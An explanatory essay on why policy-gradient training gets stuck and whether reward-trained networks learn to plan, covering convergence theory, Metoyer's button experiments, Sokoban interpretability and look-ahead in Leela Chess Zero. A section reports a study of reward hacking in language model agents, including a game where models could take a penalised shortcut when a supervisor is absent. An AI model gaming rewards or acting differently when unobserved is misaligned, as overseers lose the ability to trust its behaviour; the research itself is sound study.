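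To fix this, DeWeese and Qu have the agent pick a rule, such as "go right", and keep to it for k steps before picking again. With k = 3, trying "go right" in the left state still raises the total cost slightly, from 5 to 5.07, but trying it in the right state lowers the cost from 6 to 3.07, which is now enough to outweigh the increase. In their simulation, always going left stopped being a local optimum at k = 3. They also prove that, in general, any policy where this training stops has a cost within 8γᵏg/(1 − γ) of the best fixed rule's, where g is the largest possible cost of one step. The bound is loose, since in the example it is 41 at k = 3, although no policy can have a cost above 10, and it does not fall below 1 until k = 20. Keeping to a rule for longer also takes more computation.

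### When training must find the best policy

The single number θ can express the best policy, since always going right is θ = 1, but Bhandari and Russo point out that this isn't enough to rule out bad local optima. Their proof relies on a stronger condition. For every policy in the permitted set, the set must also contain an improved policy, which chooses in each situation the action that is best if the old policy takes over afterwards. The improved version of "always go left" is "stay where you are", which a single probability cannot express because it means going left in one state and right in the other.

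If the agent has a separate probability for each state, the trap disappears. The agent first learns to stay on the right when it starts there, because staying for even one step reduces the penalty. As it gets better at staying, the expected penalty from the right state falls. Once it stays more than three-quarters of the time, going right from the left state also reduces the penalty, and training can then reach the best policy by improving one action at a time.

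Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a general result of this kind for problems with finitely many situations and actions, where the policy has a separate adjustable score for each action in each situation. The policy converges to the best one if training uses exact gradients and small enough steps, and episodes can start in any situation. The last condition guarantees exploration. If every episode of the two-state problem began on the left, an agent that always went left would never see the right state, so it would never learn to stay there.

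So policy gradients can sometimes find a global optimum. But the theorem doesn't apply to a network that plays a video game from pixels. Such a network uses the same parameters in all situations, so a change that helps in one can do harm in another, and its designers can rarely start it from every possible state of the game. It is also much more flexible than the single probability in the two-state trap, so that example doesn't show what training will find either.

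### How long the best policy can take

The guarantee also sets no time limit. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with at most three actions in each situation, on which training needs at least this many updates to get within 0.07 of the best average return:

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

|S| is the number of situations, η is the size of each step, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1. Poor exploration is not to blame, because the result assumes exact gradients, a policy that starts with equal probabilities, and episodes that start evenly across all situations.

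The difficulty comes from a chain of situations that depend on one another. Until training has found the right actions in the earlier situations, the right action in a later one looks worse than it is. Training therefore makes that action rarer, and then takes far longer to make it likely again. Li and colleagues show that each main situation takes at least about as long as the one two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one took 1,000 updates, the situation two places later would take at least about 32,000. Continuing in steps of two, the next would take 5.6 million and the one after that 13 billion. The researchers designed the problem to be as bad as possible, so ordinary tasks may be very different.

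The right action can stay rare even in a much simpler problem. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) considers a single choice between three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing them 1, 5 and 94 percent of the time, so its average reward is about 0.15. Each update changes an option's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, the same rule that Geodesic used for competing motives. The best option's score therefore rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.85, and the second-best option's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.75, which is over four times as much, so training makes the second-best option dominant first.

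The policy then has trouble leaving the second-best option. Suppose it chooses that option 95 percent of the time, the worst 4.9 percent and the best 0.1 percent. The bad choices pull the average reward down to 0.86, so the second-best option still earns more than average. Training raises its score over 250 times as fast as the best option's. In Mei and Osband's example, ordinary training took more than 7,000 updates to escape.

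This problem has no bad local optimum, because at every point a small increase in the best option's probability would raise the reward. But anyone who stopped training after 3,000 updates would see a policy that had settled on 0.9 and might well conclude that it was permanently stuck. Reward that no longer rises noticeably is therefore weak evidence of a local optimum.

The gradient can also be tiny far from any optimum. Agarwal and colleagues describe a corridor where one of four actions leads forward and only the far end gives a reward. If the corridor has 600 squares and the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time, the gradient is at most (1/3)^150, which has 71 zeros after the decimal point, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the best. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve corridors like this in reasonable time, so the difficulty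 comes from the training method rather than the task.

Better update rules can remove some of the delay. The natural policy gradient raises an action's score in proportion to its advantage, without multiplying by its probability, so the scores of rare actions can rise quickly. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients and separate scores for each situation, this method gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many situations there are. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 20,000 updates. PPO, one of the most widely used training methods, builds on the same idea.

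Mei and Osband instead reduce the influence of choices that turn out worse than average, especially rare ones, because these make the dominant option look good. They prove that this method reaches the best policy when each situation has its own parameters, and that in its purest form it escapes bad starting points much faster. They also construct a problem with shared parameters where the method can stop at a worse policy, but on a task with images of handwritten digits, a network with shared parameters recovered from bad starting points faster than with ordinary updates. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee but gives little evidence of how often such failures occur.

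### The agents that never settled

Nobody can check every small change to a real network, so experiments rarely establish that one has reached a local optimum in the strict sense. They can show that a network ended up with less reward than it could have got. Metoyer's experiment shows this unusually clearly. Almost none of the agents that had a button for resetting their own needs learned to reach the goal behind the door, although reaching it gave more reward than any number of button presses.

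Metoyer's definition of the reward limits how much the agent can earn by pressing the button. The agent's "drive" is the sum of its squared needs, and at each step the agent earns however much the drive falls, or loses however much it rises. The three needs each start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The drive can't go below zero, so no sequence of presses can earn more than 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal can add at most 1 more.

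Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, which is related to the natural policy gradient, but this did not prevent the failure. The guarantee for the natural policy gradient assumes exact gradients and separate scores for every situation, and these networks had neither. The failure also occurred in a second task, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball. All 20 runs succeeded without the button, and none succeeded with it.

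The trained agents acted almost at random. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the typical run, close to the maximum of 1.95. They had learned little except how often to press. An agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would press on 14 percent of steps, while the trained agents pressed on 6 to 27 percent, depending on the training settings and how fast their needs grew. They still collected at least 93 percent of the possible reward for relief, because an agent that acts almost at random presses often enough to keep its needs low.

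All but one of the 80 agents with a button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of about 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. The right behaviour occurred during training, but training did not strengthen it enough. Metoyer suggests that the frequent rewards for relief outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

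The price of a press made a large difference. In one set of 20 runs, the number that solved the task was:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1 per press. On a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the agents recovered somewhere in a range of penalties that includes the point where pressing stops being worthwhile. This need not mean that they were weighing the penalty against the benefits of pressing. A random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode, so it loses about 9 points at a penalty of 0.1. Training would therefore have strongly favoured less pressing, even in a network that could not foresee anything.

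Another of Metoyer's results looks more like a real trap. When the needs grew quickly and there was no button, nine of ten agents spent their episodes picking up the key and dropping it again. Each pick-up relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. These agents averaged a return of about −0.94, although every layout that Metoyer checked had a route to the goal that would have earned at least 0.97.

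Metoyer tested whether the habit arose because it formed before the agents found the goal. In runs where needs grew somewhat more slowly, starting agents in the goal room early in training made no difference, as 10 of 20 developed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without the help. The habit did depend on a setting in the training software that rescales each batch of advantages to a standard size. With the setting on, 27 of 60 agents developed the habit, and with it off none did. Turning it off is not a solution, because agents rewarded only for the task solved it in 11 of 20 runs with rescaling and in none without.

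In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used a computer search to choose the reward. The search tried 240 ways of rewarding events such as picking up an object or opening a door, and favoured those under which new agents learned best. The chosen reward also helped on a task that the search had never used, although agents solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs. Metoyer then added a free reset button to the original key-and-door task. The average success rate over the course of training fell from 83 to 14 percent, which was lower than with no extra reward. The search was much less local than a gradient step because it judged each reward by the results of whole training runs. But none of those runs included a button, so the search could not select for rewards that would withstand one.

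### Language models that walk into the water

Language models might do better, since they start training with a lot of knowledge and can reason about their options. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by turning a set of small grid games into text. They trained four versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the goal or the scoring. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

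The clearest failure came from a game about reaching a goal on an island. The model loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the surrounding water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models mistook the water for the goal, probably because both end the game. The training method compares four attempts and strengthens those that scored above the group's average. If the model drowns after 3 steps in one attempt and wanders for 50 in the others, the drowning attempt scores above average, so training strengthens it.

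A much better policy was available. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, and several larger models reached it almost every time without any training on the game. Training did not get the 7-billion-parameter model out of the water, and the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal reliably in only one of three runs.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads straight for whatever looks promising, so it rarely tries anything else, and training then strengthens what it tried. Metoyer's agents had the opposite problem, because they kept trying everything and never settled on one behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation also qualifies the idea that knowledge makes training less local. Knowledge helps a model find some rewarded behaviour quickly, but it can also narrow the range of behaviour that training can reinforce.

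The paper describes two other games as similar failures, but they are weaker evidence. One is a simplified boat race, where the trained models stepped on and off a single arrow for about 22 points. The paper estimates a maximum score of about 50, but a larger model that completed proper laps scored only 24, so stepping on and off the arrow gave up little reward compared with the laps observed. In the other game, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers wanted to prevent models from taking the shortcut when the supervisor is away, but doing so earns more reward than the long way round. A model that learns to do this has found a higher-reward strategy, so the failure lies in the reward and not in how far training searched.

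Some of the attempted fixes have the same problem. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, and gave the model a longer record of its own moves, but they report the results for the supervisor game, where more exploration should lead a model to the shortcut. Two other fixes are relevant to the island game. Giving credit to individual moves instead of whole attempts made no difference, and neither did a small bonus for randomness. A larger bonus made the models incoherent. Random variation in single words or moves rarely adds up to a consistent attempt at a different route, just as the two-state agent never learns the value of staying on the right from occasional steps there.

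Older work shows that more persistent exploration can help. Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a simulated running robot that quickly learns to flip onto its back and wriggle forward, and then never learns to run properly. Their method rewards an agent for behaving differently from its own recent policies. On a 200-by-200 grid with one reward in the far corner, a standard learner earned nothing in its last ten episodes, while the same learner with this addition reached the reward every time. When they scattered tiny rewards across the middle of the grid, the standard learner averaged 0.01 out of a possible 1, and the modified one 0.21. A network of the same kind learned the better policy once exploration changed, so the standard learner's failure did not mean that the policy was beyond its network. This point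 applies generally, even though these learners estimate the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient.

### Stuck training and short-sighted networks

Whether training reaches a local optimum or the best policy does not show whether the network itself looks ahead. The two-state agent cannot look ahead in either case, because its entire policy is one number. If it starts at 35 percent, training takes it to the best possible policy, which is always going right. Finding the best-rewarded strategy is not evidence of foresight when that strategy is a fixed habit.

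A network could also look ahead and still be at a local optimum. For example, a chess network might compare the results of its possible moves two turns ahead. Looking three turns ahead might require changes to several parts of the network, none of which helps without the others. Training could then stop improving the network, for the same reason that the two-state agent never learns to go right. The network would still be choosing moves by their expected consequences. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability, except that here it limits a search that already exists.

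The island game may be an example of this combination. If the models' written reasoning reflects how they chose their moves, they were picking a destination and working out how to get there. Training was stuck, and the models were wrong about where the goal was, but their individual moves may have been quite sensible given where they thought it was. The reasoning might instead be a by-product, in which case the models had only learned to move towards a certain symbol.

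If a network earns less reward than it could, that is evidence against the explanation that it aims at reward and has learned how to get more of it. Such a network would take the better option. Metoyer's agents did not, so either they had not learned how to get more reward, or they had some other aim or none. Even this limited argument does not apply to the CoastRunners boat, because its loop earned more than finishing the race.

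Researchers could learn more by giving a stuck network the information it seems to lack, without training it further. If one of the island models went straight to the goal after reading that water ends the game in failure, its route must have depended on how it interpreted the water. If it kept walking into the water, a trained habit would be the better explanation. Çağatan and Zhao ran a similar test on the boat race, using a much larger model that they had not trained on the game. When they told it to complete laps, its score for real progress rose from −9 to 22. A model that completed laps without instructions scored 48, so the missing information explained only part of the difference.

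## Does a network trained only by reward learn to plan? Evidence from Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a marked target. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull. A box in a corner is stuck there for good, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, often long before the player notices.

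The scoring also rewards haste. In the usual version, a network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for completing the level, and loses 0.1 points at every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, but sometimes blocks the way to everything else. Researchers can also generate hundreds of thousands of new levels, so a network can't do well by memorising solutions.

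### Time to think

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network with a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. Each update computes a square's new numbers from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours, and from a rough summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. The researchers trained it with a policy-gradient method and gave it no simulator for trying out moves and no search procedure.

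After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. An earlier system with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84 percent. All the training levels had four boxes, but the network's performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. The designers didn't build in planning, but they did give the network a board-like memory that suits the game. This mattered a great deal, since a similar network with an unstructured memory solved only 74 percent.

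Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so they kept computing while the board stayed the same. These "thinking steps" raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. A simpler network with an unstructured memory did not improve.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects, such as coping with new situations and making good use of extra time. They questioned whether a definition based on inner workings should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it shouldn't, if the aim is to predict what the network will do. But extra thinking time could also help for another reason. Information in this network travels mostly from square to square, so extra steps let it take in distant walls and boxes. A network with a large stock of heuristics, such as "leave this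 box alone if that passage is narrow", could then apply them to a more complete picture of the board and solve more levels without representing any future moves. Success with extra boxes doesn't rule this out either, because a rule against pushing boxes into corners works for any number of boxes.

### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network and set a stricter standard. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can extract those actions from the network's activations, and if changing the activations changes what the network does in the way the simple model predicts.

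The first test uses a linear probe, which multiplies each of the network's activations by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer, such as "a box will leave this square to the left". Researchers train the probe on games the network has already played, so they know what happened next. They keep it simple because a more powerful probe might solve the puzzle itself from the positions of the boxes, which would reveal nothing about the network.

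Even a simple probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The second test, a causal intervention, changes the activations to check whether the network uses that information. Suppose two activations are 2 and 1, and the probe's weights for "left" are 1 and −1. The score for "left" is 2 − 1 = 1. If researchers add the weights to the activations, the activations become 3 and 0, and the score rises to 3. If the network uses the same pattern to decide where the box goes, the box should now go left.

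The best probe in the 2024 study predicted, for every square, the direction a box would next move from it. It scored 86 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Accuracy would be misleading because no box ever leaves most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The box probe correctly predicted about 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A similar probe for the player's own steps had an F1 score of 72.

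Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the network's activations on difficult levels to try to make it push a box in a different direction. This worked 49 percent of the time, and the failures seemed to occur mainly when the new direction would have left the box obviously stuck. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5 percent. This second count is generous, but some allowance is fair, because a network that still takes account of the walls should not push a box where it will get stuck. For the player's own steps, the two figures were only 7 and 21 percent. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go, and then to work out how to get behind them.

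### Walking in circles

During thinking steps, the represented plan also grew longer and predicted the network's later actions more accurately. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get that time.

Early in a level, the network sometimes gained extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. On hard levels, its plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60 percent faster during circles than at other times. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving replaced many of their circling steps with standing still, but the total time they spent on both stayed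 roughly the same.

So walking in circles does give the network more time to plan, but that doesn't show that it circles for that purpose. A probe trained to detect whether the network was circling scored only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes. Training could have reinforced a rule such as "keep moving until one push has strong support", because levels tended to end better when the network waited. If so, a simple habit controls when the network plans, and that habit looks as purposeful from outside as the planning does.

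### Redirecting a whole route

At about the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network of this type. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". By combining the predictions for all the squares, they could draw the network's plan as a map of arrows.

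Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, to measure how much could be predicted from the position alone. The probes on the network's activations did far better in all three layers. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input greatly improved the raw-board probes but barely helped the activation probes. The network had apparently already gathered what it needed from the surrounding squares and stored each part of the plan at the square it concerned.

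The researchers next built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. To redirect it, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the whole level by the long route. They redirected the player in half of the levels and a box in the other half. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from probes with random weights.

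| Layer changed | Player redirected | Player, random pattern | Box redirected | Box, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The gaps are large, though less precise than the decimals suggest, because the random patterns varied widely in their effect. The researchers had drawn only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples they examined, the network's map changed to show the new route. This is hard to explain if the activations control only the next move.

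These were simple levels, with both routes laid out in advance. On the hard levels of the 2024 study, interventions failed more often. One likely reason is that they changed the plan only at the current square, so the rest of the network's map still conflicted with the new direction.

Bush and colleagues also looked at when plans appear in training. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and tested each copy with and without five thinking steps. The better their probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels it solved with thinking time. We would expect this correlation if thinking time helps by improving the plan. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a network early in training is getting better at nearly everything, but it fits well with the interventions.

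### A plan that changes in time

One of the levels that Bush and colleagues designed shows a plan forming and then changing. The player stands next to a box. A target is on the other side of the box, in the entrance to a corridor. A second box and a second target are at the far end of the corridor. Pushing the first box straight ahead puts it on the first target and earns a point, but it also blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the second box.

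At first the network's map shows this mistake. The arrows lead the player to push the first box onto the target in the entrance. If the network has to act at this point, it makes the push and fails the level.

If the researchers make the network wait, a line of arrows grows backwards from the second box, along the corridor towards the entrance. This has no effect on the plan for the first box until the line reaches the entrance. The two parts of the plan then conflict, because one has the player walk through the square where the other leaves a box. The arrows near the player change, so the player will now push the first box out of the way and go into the corridor.

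This takes longer when the corridor is longer. The network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long. It needed two steps to do so at 10 squares and three at 14. The maps are better evidence of planning than this delay, which a simple warning signal spreading from the far box could also produce. They show a connected route growing along the corridor, and the interventions had shown that changing such maps changes where the network goes.

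The network could also revise a plan after it started to act. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but kept to the original route in others. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

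### How the arrows grow

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of that process through the network's parameters in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. They examined all 96 channels and found that many have a plain meaning. In one, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

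The researchers labelled 59 of these as path channels, which hold the future routes of the boxes and the player. When they erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing this information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41 percent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

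The network builds the routes with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. Suppose a box stands at the left end of an empty row and a target at the right end. One set of kernels detects the box and the target, and switches on the "box goes right" channel beside each. At every update, another kernel extends the active stretch beside the box by one square to the right, and a third extends the stretch beside the target by one square to the left. The two stretches meet in the middle and form a complete route. Other kernels turn the route by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

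These kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Nobody gave the network this rule, and the training method did not require it to learn a model.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and these values stop routes from growing through the obstacles. The kernels that extend a route can also carry a negative value back along it. In one level, a route growing backwards from a target reaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. It goes straight on, follows a bend and runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall then spreads back and erases the dead end as far as the junction. This lets the other branch grow until it meets the route coming from the box.

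Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the value at the wall positive. The network then kept the dead end in its plan and planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the plan in 85 percent of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 49 percent in the channels for nearer moves. The researchers think negative values in the channels for nearer moves also have other functions, such as selecting between competing routes.

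Those contests occur when two routes would push a box in different directions at the same square. The channels for different directions suppress one another there, so soon only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one quickly disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The network's signal for a route weakens as the route gets longer, and the network fails on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide. Guided by this account, the researchers strengthened the relevant connections by 20 percent, and the network then solved such levels up to 25 squares wide. They found similar channels and kernels in four other networks they had trained separately. In the main network, the competition between directions was present after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

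Nobody has found how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and small changes to the layout that should make no difference sometimes change its plan.

### Are the alternatives really compared?

The researchers who have studied these networks most closely have not always agreed on whether the networks search. The 2024 study defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded at the time, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could read its estimate of how well the level would go, but found no separate values for rival plans. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

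Bush and colleagues, by contrast, describe the network as searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and evaluating its plans as it goes. Their main evidence for evaluation is examples in which the network dropped an impossible route, or planned to put two boxes on one target and then sent one elsewhere. By 2025 several members of the first team had moved closer to this view, arguing that activity in the path channels works rather like a measure of value and that the network is a mesa-optimiser.

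One of their experiments shows how crude this measure is. They started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each was two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network kept the shorter one. It normally picks short routes, but apparently only because they tend to connect first. Nothing in the process seems to add up the penalty for each route, although every extra step loses 0.1 points.

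The network therefore generates alternative routes and drops some because of what would happen if it followed them, such as a route that would push a box through a wall. This goes well beyond heuristics. But when two routes are both possible, the network seems to choose by strength and timing, without comparing their results. It is fair to call this "planning". Whether it also counts as "search" depends on how much comparison the word requires, and "mesa-optimiser" is more of a stretch because it also requires an explicit objective.

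The process can also fail in simple ways. In one level, the network kept trying to put two boxes on the same target until time ran out. A program that compared complete plans would have detected that this could never finish the level.

### A network that forages

Sokoban shows the whole board at once, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Planning might be much harder to learn without these advantages. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The network sees only a small area around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health and reserves above half.

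The trained network explored each new landscape in widening loops, then began to return directly to places where it had found food. It favoured places where it had seen more prey and avoided those where it had met more predators. A network without memory did much worse. Probes could read the first network's position as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret as a sign of memory and planning.

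The evidence for memory is good, but the evidence for planning is much weaker than in Sokoban. Even if the network had no plan, a probe that could read only its current position could predict its future position better than chance, because the landscape has edges and the network tends to return to its starting point. A network near the northern edge, for example, will probably be further south 100 steps later. To show that the network had a plan, researchers would have to change the represented destination and see whether the network went to the new one, as they did in Sokoban.

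Reward alone did not produce the readable positions either. The researchers had also trained the network to report its own location. When they removed this extra objective, their probes did no better than chance, and the network did worse in large landscapes. ForageWorld is therefore a poor example of planning that emerges from reward alone, though it suggests that a small additional objective can help a network learn what it does not learn from reward alone.

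There is better evidence that planning does not depend on one special network design. The 2024 study also trained a network with no memory between moves. A probe on this network predicted the movements of boxes about as well as one on the recurrent network, though the network solved fewer of the difficult levels. Its plan formed from layer to layer instead of from step to step. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of this kind, and early evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether networks in general learn to plan in environments in general.

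### What the plans are for

A network can plan routes for boxes without having any further aim. Bush and colleagues tested their network on some levels with the player removed, where no action could change anything and so no plan could earn a reward. The network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, although in some levels they later faded. The presence of boxes and targets seems to be enough to start the planning.

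This fits the experiment with the two unfinished routes. A network that pursued reward would prefer the 7-square route because each step carries a penalty, but this one kept whichever route made the stronger connection. If its plans have a goal, it is getting boxes to targets, which nearly always coincided with reward in training.

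## Does planning decide the move? Evidence from chess and Go

Researchers could often change the route a Sokoban network took by rewriting its internal plan. Chess is a harder test of whether plans control behaviour, because strong players also rely on a lot of stored knowledge, such as where a knight works well and when a king is in danger. A network could work out a winning line and still choose another move because of that knowledge.

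### A network that imitates a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It combines a hand-written search algorithm with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each legal move, and the value output estimates who will win. The search uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches.

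To study planning inside the network, researchers switch off the search and play the move that the policy output rates highest. The network then chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, yet it still plays far better than most people. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) puts the network's rating on the chess site Lichess at over 2600.

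Leela is a less pure case of training by reward than the Sokoban networks. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that Leela's policy output learns to match how often the search visited each move. If the search spent 700 of its 1,000 visits on a knight move and 300 on a pawn move, training pushes the policy output towards probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Winning affects the policy output only indirectly, because the value output learns from the results of games and the search visits moves more often if they lead to highly valued positions. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

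Leela was trained to match the choices of a program that looks ahead, so look-ahead would be less surprising in Leela than in a Sokoban network. But this training did not guarantee that look-ahead would develop, because a network could match many of those choices by recognising familiar patterns.

### The third move

Jenner and colleagues searched for signs of look-ahead in chess puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, it should already have information about the rook's move.

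The test used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a smaller version of it did not. Look-ahead is especially likely to matter in these positions, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

Each layer of Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this made the winning move less likely, the original activations for that square must have held information that Leela's choice of move depended on.

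In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. The researchers compared this with copying each of 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of those 61 in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50 percent into 37 percent.

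They also traced how this information reaches the decision. Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention heads pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passes it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head has 4,096 connections, one for every ordered pair of squares. Cutting only the connection between those two moves' squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, cutting the single connection lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

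Other attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to compute what a rook on h4 would do before any rook has moved there.

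A simple probe predicted the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These experiments achieved less than those in Sokoban. In the podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner explains that the team could damage Leela's play by removing the pattern the probe had found, but that random changes did about as much damage. The team could not write a different future move into the network and make it play towards that move. In some puzzles, none of the interventions had any effect.

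The team uses "look-ahead" to mean only that Leela represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Leela might do this by working backwards from a promising checkmate or by comparing what follows from several moves. Jenner describes an informal test on positions where either of two moves starts a winning sequence. Leela's estimate of its chances stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves and dropped only when they interfered with both. This suggests that Leela kept track of both options, but the team ran the test on only a few puzzles.

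### Look-ahead or long patterns?

One critic argued that Leela might simply recognise patterns that span several moves. Human players know many of these, such as a sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. A network could store thousands of them, each including the square where a piece has to land later. Altering the activations for h4 would then spoil the pattern, and a probe could read the rook's move from the stored pattern. Planning and pattern recognition therefore both predict most of what Jenner and colleagues found. Their predictions differ mainly on unfamiliar positions, where only a general planning procedure should still work.

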